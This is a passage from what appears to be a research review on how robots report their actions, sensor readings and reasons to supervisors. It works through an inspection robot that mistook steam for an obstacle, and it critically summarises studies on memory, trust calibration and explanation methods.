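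The evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The researchers appear to have pooled each person's three ratings, so seven people count as 21 observations. The ratings also measure only whether people felt they understood what the vehicle was doing, and nobody checked whether they were right. Participants had rated their existing knowledge above 6 out of 7, so they may have found the extra detail redundant.

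Less experienced operators can need more explanation. In *Levels of explanation*, Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024) studied 60 engineering students who had never operated a robot remotely. The robot drove itself through a mock clinic until it met an obstacle, then told the student how to steer around it. The most detailed level of explanation gave eight instructions, one at a time. The middle level combined them into four, and the lowest gave a single summary in advance. Each student tried all three levels. Half had 70 seconds per obstacle, and the rest had no time limit.

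In both groups, the advance summary led to the slowest times and the most collisions, wrong moves and requests for help. Without a time limit, students made fewer errors with eight instructions than with four. Under time pressure, the two levels did not differ significantly. The middle and lowest levels were both brief, so much of the gap between them probably comes from timing, which suggests reporting each step as it happens. However, these messages told people what to do next, while a supervisor reading an activity report only has to decide whether to step in.

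### Summaries of long histories

A supervisor who returns at the end of a shift may ask what the robot did all day. *STaR* (2026) explains that passing the robot's whole history to an AI model takes too much computing power, and that irrelevant material makes the model more likely to invent details. The software therefore has to retrieve only what the question requires, or summarise the history in advance.

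Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, do both with a tree of memories for the humanoid robot ARMAR-7. Individual scenes are at the bottom, and above them are events, goals and broader summaries, such as one for each day. A language model updates the tree as the robot works, and another searches it from the top down to answer questions.

Each memory also has an expiry time, for example 15 minutes for a raw observation and a day for a goal. When a memory expires, a language model rates its relevance using rules learned from users' feedback, and the software either keeps the memory longer or deletes it. A placeholder replaces each deleted memory, so the robot can tell a user that it has forgotten something.

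On simulated household tasks and 20.5 hours of real recordings, the system reduced memory size by 45% and the computing needed to answer a question by 35%. Because it forgot some information, it did roughly half as well in the first round of questions as a version that kept everything. Its accuracy rose by 70% in the second round, after feedback. However, the test made learning easy, because the feedback restated each question as an instruction to always remember that kind of thing, and the next question was about a similar event.

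Those expiry times could erase the evidence of the inspection robot's mistake. The robot would delete the laser reading after 15 minutes unless the language model rated it as relevant, but it would keep "read the gauge by the east corridor" all day. The supervisor would learn what the robot did but could no longer find out about the steam. A rule to keep every reading that changed a route would prevent this.

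The tree is also a poor source of answers about the present because it updates slowly. When ARMAR-7 ran the system live for several weeks, updates took 47 seconds on average and up to 7.2 minutes. A supervisor asking a minute after the robot turned east might get an answer describing what it was doing before the turn, so reports on current activity should come directly from the execution trace.

Other recent work supports keeping original records alongside summaries. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) compares ways for a robot to decide which room to search first. A language model chose the right room 85% of the time when it had a full history of sightings, and 76% to 77% of the time when it had only summaries. Adding summaries to the full history made no measurable difference. In *Learning to Live* (2026), a robot's memory of 24 hours in an office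 building consists of timestamped written descriptions with links to the original video frames. The links would let a supervisor check an answer against the video.

To answer some questions, a robot must both search its records and go and look. *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025) describes a robot with records of ten runs over five months. One user asked it to inspect a fire extinguisher and say whether it had been in its usual place over the past few months.

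### What the robot must log

| Part of the answer | What to log |
|---|---|
| Current action | When each action starts and ends, and whether it succeeds |
| Goal | A link from each action to the step and goal it serves |
| Progress | The current step, the amount completed and the expected total |
| Past activity | Every change of plan, including the plan it replaced |
| Places and objects | Map labels, and the identity of each object handled |
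| Age of the report | When the robot last made contact |

Han, Allspaw and colleagues point out that ordinary log files are hard to search because they do not connect related data. They recommend linking explanations at different levels of detail to the same source data, so that a person can ask for more detail without starting again.

Storage limits how much raw data a robot can keep. One research robot that Han, Allspaw and colleagues mention typically produced 0.1 gigabytes a minute, or 48 gigabytes over an eight-hour shift. The table entries take up far less space, and selected sensor data can be stored with them.

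A robot's reported progress needs an independent check because the robot can log a failed step as complete. Asking an AI model to judge progress from camera images may not be enough if the model also sees the log. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) describes experiments in which models received images of a robot at work, along with a line of text claiming that the robot was making progress or regressing. The text influenced the models' judgements.

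### Robots without explicit goals

All of this assumes the control software contains goals to report. A controller that has learned to turn camera images directly into movement may have no goals that anyone can read out. Its log would record that the inspection robot is walking east, but not that it is going to the gauge.

In *Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments*, Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues (2021) recover goals from human demonstrations. An operator drove a wheeled robot around an inspection site five times, with the obstacles in different places but the same points to inspect. Software inferred where the operator was heading at each moment and labelled the recordings with those goals. Neural networks then learned from the labelled recordings to predict the robot's path over the next five seconds, and the robot used these predictions to steer.

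The reports combine the predicted path with the objects that most affect the prediction, in messages such as "Turning left to avoid a barrel". The researchers did not test these messages with users. The software can measure the barrel's influence on the path by checking how the prediction changes with the object, but "to avoid" is an interpretation of that influence. The reports cover only a few seconds, so a supervisor would learn about the turn but not how much of the inspection remained.

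If a controller was not trained with goals, an outside program can still guess the robot's goal from its movements. The guess may stay uncertain for a long time, since a robot walking east could be heading for the gauge or its charger, and its movements won't show which until the two routes separate. Until then, the report should separate the observation from the guess, as in "Walking east, probably to the gauge."

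## Explaining what the robot senses

A sensing report also has to separate what the robot measured from what its software inferred. The inspection robot reported an obstacle in the west corridor. Its scanner had measured how far its laser beams travelled before something reflected them, and software inferred from those distances that an object was in the way.

### What a sensing report can contain

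| Content | In the corridor | What the robot must store |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | At 10:00:01 the laser scanner picked up reflections from halfway along the west corridor | The sensor, time, place and measurements |
| Inferred object | There is an obstacle in the west corridor | The label, linked to the readings behind it |
| Probability | The chance of a blockage is 0.7 | The belief before and after the reading |
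| Sensor's limits | The scanner cannot tell steam from a solid surface | The sensor's error rates and the conditions in which they hold |

If the robot reports only "obstacle", a supervisor has no reason to doubt it. If it also reports its confidence of 0.7, the supervisor knows that it could be wrong, but not how, and has nothing to check. The sensor reading adds the obstacle's location, so a supervisor who knows about the steaming valve there can suspect that the robot may have detected steam.

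Someone who has not heard about the valve needs to know the sensor's limits. If the robot adds that its scanner cannot distinguish steam from a solid surface, they have a reason to check the camera image or call a colleague on site before accepting the longer route.

The robot may not have this information. It can calculate error rates from its sensor model, but the inspection robot's model does not account for steam. If the supervisor asked how reliable the scanner was, the robot would report the rates it had used, which would be wrong for this corridor. Developers therefore have to record the conditions in which they measured a sensor's accuracy, such as "tested in clear air", so that the robot can include them in its answer.

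### How the robot arrives at 0.7

Two numbers describe the scanner's accuracy. The detection rate is the chance that it registers an obstacle when the corridor is blocked, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it does so when the corridor is clear. Suppose these are 0.84 and 0.12. The first is seven times the second, which is the factor of seven used earlier. Before the scan, the robot puts the chance of a blockage at 0.25. Bayes' rule then gives:

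P(blocked | reading) = (0.84 × 0.25) / (0.84 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 0.75) = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7

Over 100 visits, the corridor would be blocked 25 times, and the scanner would detect 21 of those blockages. It would also raise 9 false alarms on the 75 visits when the corridor was clear. So 21 of the 30 alarms, or 70%, would be correct.

On the other 70 visits the scanner would detect nothing, but the corridor would still be blocked on 4 of them. When the robot reports "no obstacle detected", there is still about a 6% chance that the corridor is blocked, so the robot should not shorten the report to "the corridor is clear".

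The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the corridor were blocked only one time in 20, the same scanner reading would give a probability of 0.27. A supervisor who thinks 0.7 is too high may doubt either the scanner or the starting estimate, and a robot that has stored only the final figure cannot show which one led to the high figure.

Steam makes the false-alarm rate much higher than 0.12. If the detection and false-alarm rates were both 0.98, the reading would carry no information, so the chance of a blockage would stay at 0.25 and the robot would have gone west.

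Scanning again would make the mistake worse if the robot treated the second reading as independent evidence. The odds of a blockage would rise from 7:3 to 49:3, a probability of 0.94, even though the same steam caused both readings. A sensor with different weaknesses would provide better evidence.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested whether sensor readings and probabilities help people decide when to believe a robot. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played three simulated missions with a scouting robot. They acted on the robot's advice but did not supervise it.

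Each mission involved searching eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart the whole search.

One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so the robot occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Its chemical sensor and microphone worked normally. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), a later paper that summarises the experiment, puts the faulty version's overall accuracy at 80%.

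Some participants heard only the robot's verdict. Others also heard how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or what its three sensors had detected. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), adds groups that heard about the chemical sensor and camera but not the microphone. (A POMDP is a model for making decisions based on uncertain beliefs.) The first paper analyses 140 people and the second 202. The averages for the shared conditions are almost identical, so the two papers evidently describe the same participants and should count as one experiment.

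These are the companion paper's results for the robot with the faulty camera:

| Average | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt they understood its decisions (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
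| Followed the robot's advice | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

Three sensor readings and confidence levels each did significantly better than both two readings and the verdict alone on every measure except how often people followed the advice. Two readings did not do significantly better than the verdict alone. A participant who learns that the camera has detected no gunmen, but suspects that it misses some, still doesn't know whether to put on the gear. The microphone can be used to check the camera, because a hostile conversation in an apparently empty building suggests that the camera is wrong.

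Participants could use the robot's confidence level instead of cross-checking the sensors themselves. It fell when the sensors disagreed, so people could learn to be careful whenever it dropped below, say, 75%. The inspection robot's confidence of 0.7 can't be used this way, because the robot has no data that conflicts with the scanner's and would report 0.7 for both a pallet and steam.

Calibrated trust means relying on the robot when it is reliable, and people's decisions are better evidence of this than their trust ratings. Someone who always obeyed a robot with 80% accuracy would be right about 80% of the time. People who heard only the verdict did worse than this, while those with three readings or a confidence level did better, so they must have rejected some of the bad advice. The higher trust ratings are therefore not necessarily a failure, even though people trusted the faulty robot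 almost as much as the perfect one, which scored between 6.2 and 6.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that people rated the robot more highly because the explanations had made it more useful.

With the perfect robot, none of the explanations made a significant difference.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The two-sensor groups took part in an earlier round, and their messages included extra sentences about the protective gear. In the companion paper, everyone Wang and colleagues excluded for incomplete data came from groups that received explanations, so those groups may have kept only their more patient members. These exclusions are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Of the 25 people assigned to the faulty robot with three readings, 18 remained in the analysis. If the other seven had failed every mission, the success rate would have been about 67%, still higher than the 52% for the verdict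 alone.

Participants who received a confidence level felt they understood the robot's decisions about as well as those who received three readings, even though a percentage doesn't show how the robot works. Nobody tested whether participants actually understood the robot. A percentage also can't show that the camera is broken, so a supervisor who has to get the robot repaired needs the readings.

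Wang and colleagues also wrote a template for disclosing a sensor's accuracy, as in "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." The robot would calculate the percentage from its sensor model. None of the groups received this sentence, so the experiment did not test whether telling people about a sensor's limits improves their decisions.

### Touch forces and planned steps

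The scouting robot's software interpreted its readings before describing them, for example as "a friendly conversation". Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, tested something closer to raw sensor data. Their robot opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps that must be pushed or pinched before they turn. It had learned from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove containing 26 force sensors. A display of the forces shows viewers how hard the robot is pressing, which an ordinary video does not.

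The 150 participants only watched videos of the robot, one of it opening a bottle and one of it failing to open the same bottle. One group got no explanation. The touch group also saw a picture of the gripper, coloured from green for no force to red for strong force. The planning group saw a diagram of the robot's steps, such as grasp, push and twist, which changed as the robot worked. A fourth group saw both displays, and at the end a fifth read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

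Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. Next, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The averages appear in *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019).

| Explanation | Trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
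|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Touch forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces and steps | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The touch display alone did not significantly improve trust or predictions, and adding it to the planned steps made almost no difference. Yet the robot itself opened bottles more reliably when it combined the force data with its plan than when it used either alone. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that force information may be too tedious to give people a sense that the robot is acting rationally. Viewers also had to work out what a red patch on the gripper meant for the next step, whereas the diagram named the steps.

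However, nobody asked participants what caused the failed attempt. A technician might learn from the touch display that the gripper had barely pressed on the cap, which a list of steps would not show. Similarly, the inspection robot's laser distances would mean little to most people watching it walk, but an engineer investigating the detour would want them.

The trust ratings don't show whether trust was better calibrated. Every participant had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, and the experiment gives no reason to consider a rating of 83 more accurate than one of 72. Edmonds and colleagues treat the predictions as a second measure of trust, but a person can also correctly predict the actions of a robot they expect to fail. The text group had the lowest average trust of all the groups, even though it predicted the robot's actions significantly better than the group without an explanation.

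### Passengers who hear a car's mistakes

A detailed sensing report also makes the robot's mistakes more obvious. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, studied how this affects passengers by giving 39 people three rides in a virtual-reality driving simulator, each about four minutes long and in varying order. The car announced what it had detected and why it was stopping, moving or changing lanes. It drove without mistakes on every ride, and the passengers could not take control.

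On one ride, the wording was vague enough to hide any errors. Cars and bicycles were "vehicles", pedestrians were "road users", and a red light was a "traffic sign". The other two rides used specific wording. On one, one of the 22 announcements was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, including an announcement that the car was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green.

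The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7. The last row, from the preprint *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), shows how often passengers pressed a button to signal that they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
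| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on the other two. They also felt significantly less safe on it than on the ride with one error, but the difference from the vague ride was not significant. Their desire to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors.

Frequent errors therefore make passengers less comfortable, but the study did not measure whether their trust became better calibrated. Measuring this would require letting passengers choose when to rely on the car and checking whether they chose well. The right level of trust is also unclear. The car's driving gave no cause for anxiety, but a real car that misidentified half of what it announced probably would not drive perfectly for long, so some distrust would be reasonable.

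The passengers' comments hint at what changed. After the ride with many errors, one person said they had wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to check that the car was making the right decisions. Such checking spoils the ride for a passenger, but it is part of a supervisor's job.

*What did my car say?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a simulated driving study with 232 participants. Errors in the car's explanations made participants less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. The errors also lowered their ratings of how well the car drove, although the driving was identical.

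Vague explanations made passengers no more comfortable than specific ones with one error, and several passengers complained that the vague ones were unclear. Vague wording helped mainly when the car was making many mistakes, which is when a supervisor most needs to know about them. Omeiza and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the needs of different people. A passenger may not need to hear that the car has mistaken one vehicle for another, but the scouting experiment suggests that exposing faults improves the decisions of people who can intervene. No study described here measured both comfort and calibrated trust.

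### Why a robot cannot see something

Sometimes it is useful for a robot to explain why a sensor has failed to detect something. Kaspar is a child-sized humanoid robot that works with autistic children, who often find it hard to imagine what another person can see. *Kaspar Causally Explains*, by Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues, describes games in which the robot asks a child to show it a picture of a particular animal. A person then asks the child whether Kaspar can see the picture. If the child answers wrongly, Kaspar gives the reason, for example "I cannot see it because you are holding it too high."

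The software uses a small model of the conditions under which Kaspar can see the animal. Kaspar's eyes must be open and uncovered, with nothing blocking the view. The child must also have chosen the right picture and be holding it the right way up, at a suitable height, distance and position. If Kaspar cannot see the animal, the software looks for the unmet conditions that caused the failure.

This is harder when there are two problems at once. Suppose Kaspar's eyes are shut and the picture has also fallen off the table. Write *e* = 1 if the eyes are shut and *p* = 1 if the picture has fallen, with 0 for the opposite in each case. Kaspar can see the lion when this equals 1:

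sight = 1 − max(*e*, *p*)

Putting the picture back changes *p* to 0, but sight stays at 0 because the eyes are still shut. A simple test of what would have happened without the fall would therefore wrongly suggest that the fall did not matter. Araujo and colleagues instead use a definition of cause by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows the software to change other conditions during the test. With the eyes open, whether Kaspar can see depends only on whether the picture has fallen. The same reasoning applies to the eyes, so the fallen picture and the shut eyes are both causes.

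A robot that names only one of these causes can mislead people about how to fix the problem. If Kaspar mentions only the fallen picture, a child who picks it up will find that Kaspar still can't see it. If an inspection robot has steam in front of it and dirt on its scanner, it should report both, or the supervisor may close the valve and not know why the corridor still looks blocked.

The method can find only causes that a developer has included in the model. A human operator enters the relevant conditions, such as whether Kaspar is wearing a blindfold, because the robot doesn't detect them itself. An explanation is therefore only as accurate as the operator's input. Araujo and colleagues tested how satisfied healthy adults were with the explanations, so their evaluation does not show whether the explanations help autistic children.

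### Questions about what the robot saw earlier

A supervisor may also ask when the robot last saw the west corridor clear, or where it saw a missing tool. To answer, the robot needs a record of where things were and when. *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment* (Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone, 2025) presents DAAAM, a system that builds a three-dimensional map with a history. It is designed for questions such as "where and when did you last see the red screwdriver?"

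DAAAM uses colour images with depth measurements. Ten times a second, it divides the scene into separate objects and tracks them. Describing every object in every image would take too long, so the software looks for a small set of images that shows each object at least once, preferably large and near the centre. An AI model then writes detailed descriptions of many objects in one batch.

The software places each object on the map and merges repeated sightings of it, keeping each description and its time. It also groups nearby places into regions and summarises what each contains. To answer a question, a language model searches the map for objects that match a description, or looks up information about a region or the robot itself.

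On an extended set of questions about long recordings, DAAAM's accuracy was 53.6% higher than that of the strongest competing method. Its position and time errors were each about 22% smaller. However, the tests supplied the robot's exact position, which a real robot has to estimate. DAAAM also had trouble with questions about small objects and with some questions whose answers were in the map but hard for its search tools to extract, such as whether the robot had been driving on the left side of the pavement.

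Gorlo and colleagues also found an ambiguity in the original test questions. For "Where is the yellow police call pole?", the answer marked as correct was where the robot was when it saw the pole, not where the pole was. A supervisor sending someone to fetch a tool needs the tool's position, but one checking whether the robot had a clear view needs to know where the robot was standing.

Other researchers have since developed similar maps. *SuperMap* (2026) compares the model Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers from a stored map with its answers from raw video. In one example, the model had to trace a bag's past movements to find an item that had fallen out. The map recorded where the bag had been at each time, so the model could look this up. Its answers from video relied on guesses about what usually happens, and included more invented details when the question was about earlier events. These examples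 are illustrative, and the model was already old by late 2026, so newer models may handle video better.

*GESTO* (2026) points out that most maps of this kind leave out what people were doing. That can matter when a robot has to explain a change in its surroundings, such as a corridor that filled with steam after a technician opened a valve. *R4DSG* (2026) describes a memory for long first-person videos. Each entry records a time period, a place, an activity and the objects involved, with optional information for answering "why" questions.

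A history of scans could help the inspection robot's supervisor recognise steam even if no one had told the robot about it, because a cloud changes shape between scans and a pallet does not. But the robot would have to keep the scans themselves, because the descriptions DAAAM stores are inferred by an AI model. If the model described the steam as a grey wall, the map would contain a grey wall with a precise position and time.

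## Explaining why the robot acted

Stored scans can show that the inspection robot's laser detected something in the west corridor, but not that the robot went east because of it. To explain the detour, the robot has to connect the reading to its decision.

### Causes, reasons and justifications

A *cause* of an action is anything that helped bring it about. A *reason* is a goal or belief that the robot acted on. A *justification* is a fact that makes the action a good choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* similarly distinguishes "motivating" reasons, which guide a person who acts, from "normative" reasons, which favour or justify the action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer.

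The corridor example shows how a cause, a reason and a justification differ. The steam caused the detour, but it was not one of the robot's reasons, because the robot had no belief about steam. Its reasons were its goal of reaching the gauge quickly and its belief that the west corridor was probably blocked. Nothing justified the detour, since the robot could have walked west in 4 minutes. The choice followed correctly from the robot's belief (10 minutes is less than 11), so the mistake was in the belief.

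A fact can also justify an action without being the reason for it. Suppose someone had just mopped the west corridor and the robot did not know. The wet floor would have made east the better route but played no part in the decision. If the robot learned about the floor later and gave it as the explanation, the explanation would be unfaithful, however sensible it sounded.

Whether a supervisor needs reasons or causes depends on what they want to do with the answer. Sakai and Nagai follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in dividing "why?" into "what for?" and "how come?", and consider "what for?" particularly important. In the corridor example, "what for?" is the less useful question because the supervisor already knows the robot's goal. To prevent another detour, the supervisor needs to find out how the robot came to believe there was a blockage.

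Control software stores goals and beliefs, but few of the physical causes behind them. Most methods for answering "why?" therefore find reasons.

### Tracing an action back through the program

Some robots make their high-level decisions with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program. Its beliefs are the facts it treats as true, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, usually with a plan for each. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that answers questions about programs written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language.

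A Gwendolen programmer writes each plan in this form:

event : {guard} ← steps

The program can use the plan if the event has occurred and the guard, a condition, follows from its current beliefs and goals. The inspection robot might have two plans:

- new goal "read the gauge" : {west corridor blocked} ← walk east, take the reading
- new goal "read the gauge" : {west corridor clear} ← walk west, take the reading

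These guards test whether a statement is true, so the robot also needs a rule that treats "west corridor blocked" as true whenever the probability of a blockage is above 0.6.

In each cycle, Gwendolen picks an intention, finds the plans that fit it, selects one, carries out the next step and then updates its beliefs from the sensors. Koeman and colleagues' tool logs the important events in each cycle, such as a guard that proved true or a plan that the program selected. It logs changes instead of copying the program's entire state, which keeps the log small enough not to slow the robot much. Each intention has a number, so the tool can follow one task even if the robot switches between several.

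When the supervisor asks why the robot walked east, the tool searches the log backwards:

1. It finds the most recent plan, under the same intention, that includes walking east.
2. It finds the guard that made the plan usable, "west corridor blocked".
3. It finds the event that called for a plan, which was the new goal of reading the gauge.
4. It puts these into words, using a dictionary that a developer has written for the application.

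The tool stops there by default, because a full chain of reasons could go back to the start of the program. The supervisor can click on a belief to see where it came from. For "west corridor blocked", the tool would show that the robot perceived it.

The chain then ends, because the tool's rules treat perception as needing no further explanation. The supervisor would be able to trace the explanation back to the false belief, but not to the laser reading or the steam. A developer could fix this by linking each perceived belief to the sensor data behind it, which the robot needs for its sensing reports anyway.

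The tool has a less obvious gap when two plans are usable at once. By default, Gwendolen picks the one that comes first in the program, but the explanation doesn't mention this order. It gives only the chosen plan's event and guard, even though the other plan had the same event and its guard was also true.

Koeman and colleagues tried the tool on a program for a drone that inspects oil rigs. The drone chooses a route between the rig's legs based on the wind and how much risk it may take. The program's developers said the explanations would be useful to the drone's operators, but the operators did not test them. The tool also could not answer "why not?" questions.

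### Keeping only what separates the action from the foil

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a method for answering "why X instead of F?", where F is the foil. The method uses a goal-plan tree, which shows the robot's goals, the ways to achieve each goal and the conditions for each way. It can also include the robot's preferences, so it can explain a choice between two usable plans.

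In Winikoff's example, a software agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or one borrowed from a colleague. The agent fetches its own card. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, but only two answer "why your own card instead of a colleague's?"

| Part of the full answer | Kept in the contrastive answer? |
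|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | No |
| A staff card was available | No |
| Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out | No |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No |
| It had its own card | Yes |
| It preferred using its own card to borrowing one | Yes |

The software decides what to keep by finding the lowest point in the tree above both the action and the foil, which here is the goal of getting a staff card. Everything higher up applies equally to both cards, so it cannot explain the choice between them. The software keeps the preferences and failed conditions that settled the choice at that point, along with any goals and conditions further down the branch the agent took.

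It also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that a person who asks about action X was not surprised by anything before it. If the person doesn't state a foil, the software works out an answer for every action that could have replaced X and combines the answers.

A full explanation of the inspection robot's action might include that its battery was charged and that no technician was available to read the gauge instead. The answer to why it went east rather than west would include only that the west corridor was blocked and the east one was open.

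Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, comparing the two for every action and every possible foil in 1,000 randomly generated trees of at least 20 nodes each. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median contrastive explanation stopped getting longer, so the reduction depends on the length of the full explanation. In the coffee example, the contrastive explanation is two thirds shorter.

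Participants in Winikoff's study did not always prefer shorter explanations. Winikoff recruited people through Prolific and analysed 104 responses. Participants read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for all six situations.

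People preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. The foils probably explain much of this. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. That answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake, but not someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake then. The full explanation added that the first side was ready.

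The drone's explanation had a similar problem. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that it flew there rather than charging straight away because it was not yet at the station. Most readers would probably have expected it to go to the rescuer instead, and only the full explanation included the low battery, which was why it did not. A robot should therefore take the foil, the alternative it compares its action with, from the person's question where it can.

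People trusted the robots more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a scale of 1 to 5, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 with full explanations. Among people who received no explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those for either kind of explanation. In two situations, people given full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none. Contrastive and full explanations did not differ significantly in perceived quality or in whether they had the right amount of detail.

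The trust results warrant some caution. The difference for the drone only just reached significance (p = 0.042), and Winikoff had excluded 27 people because their answers to two sets of trust questions did not match. Both systems also behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was appropriate, but the study cannot show whether a contrastive explanation would help a supervisor notice a mistake like the inspection robot's. Its participants read short descriptions and did not supervise a robot.

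### Explaining an action by the step it makes possible

A robot with a task planner can explain an action by naming a later action that depends on it. Planning researchers call this connection a causal link, which consists of an earlier action, one of its effects, and a later action that needs that effect. For example, a robot has to be at a gauge to take a reading. If walking through the east corridor gets it there, the robot can explain that it is walking through the corridor in order to take the reading.

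These links are easy to compute. For each condition an action needs, the software finds the nearest earlier action in the plan that produces it. PlanVerb uses these links to describe task plans.

Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* (2022), show that the method can produce nonsensical explanations. In their example, a robot has to serve a cola from a fridge and make sure that the fridge always contains one. The fridge holds only one can, so the robot can refill it only when it is empty. Serving the cola empties the fridge and so makes refilling possible, which leads the software to explain that the robot served the cola in order to refill the fridge.

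The link is real, but this explanation treats *enabling* an action as if it were *requiring* it. The empty fridge makes refilling necessary, but the robot did not empty it for that purpose. The inspection robot could make the same mistake after opening a fire door, walking through and shutting it. Because only an open door can be shut, the robot might explain that it opened the door in order to shut it.

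Lindner and Olz use a test to distinguish facts that require an action from facts that only enable it. A fact that is true just before an action *requires* the action if, had the fact been false, the robot could have reached its goal without that action, using only some or all of the steps that follow. A fact that is a condition for the action but fails this test only *enables* it. For example, an open fire door requires the robot to shut it after walking through, because the robot would not have needed to shut a door that was already shut. The open door enables the walk, because the robot could not have walked through if the door had been shut earlier.

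The test also finds connections that causal links miss. Suppose a robot passes too close to someone and then apologises. The robot can apologise at any time, so the apology has no preconditions and no causal link connects it to the close pass. But without the close pass, the robot would not have needed to apologise.

If a robot serves coffee with a glass of water, both actions achieve the goal of serving a drink, so the test does not show which one the robot meant as the drink. The test also takes much longer than finding causal links, because the computation can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For a real robot's three-step plan of asking someone to open a door, going through and asking someone to close it, generating the explanations took 120 milliseconds in total. Lindner and Olz did not test the explanations with users.

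Neither version explains the choice of corridor, because the link from walking to reading applies to both routes.

### Explaining a vote among advisers

Some robots choose actions by adding up scores. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) explains the decisions of a navigation system built from "Advisors", small procedures that each represent one consideration, such as getting close to the target. The robot first applies a few simple rules. For example, if the target is in view with nothing in the way, the robot goes towards it. If the rules do not determine an action, each Advisor scores every remaining action from 0 to 10, and the robot takes the one with the highest total.

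A high score may mean little if an adviser scores everything highly. WHY therefore compares each score with the same adviser's other scores:

t = (c − mean) / standard deviation

Here *c* is the adviser's score for the chosen action, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its scores for all the available actions. Korpan and colleagues give an example with four advisers and four actions, in which the robot chooses action D:

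| Adviser's aim | A | B | C | D | t for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The target adviser's scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.69, so t = (10 − 3) / 4.69 = 1.49. The obstacle adviser also gives D a 10, but it scores B and C almost as highly, so its t is only 0.71.

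WHY turns these values into phrases. Values above 1.5 become "really wants", and values from 0.75 to 1.5 become "wants". Values below −0.75 get matching negative phrases, and WHY leaves out those between −0.75 and 0.75. In the example, the robot explains that it moved forward because it wants to get close to the target, although it does not want to go somewhere it has already been.

That explanation leaves out the obstacle adviser, which settled the vote. Without it, C and D would tie on 12 points each, and the robot would choose between them at random. WHY omits this adviser because it barely distinguishes D from the other good options, but D won by only one point. The explanation would be more faithful if the software removed each adviser in turn and checked whether the result changed.

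WHY can also answer "why not B?" It compares each adviser's t for B with its t for D, the chosen action, and mentions only differences greater than 1 in either direction. The robot would answer that B leads somewhere new, but D gets it closer to the target.

If asked how sure it is, the robot would say that it is not sure because its reasons conflict. WHY bases this answer partly on a measure of agreement among advisers that uses only the chosen action's total score. If four advisers all gave an action the same score of 5 out of 10, the measure would still show maximum disagreement.

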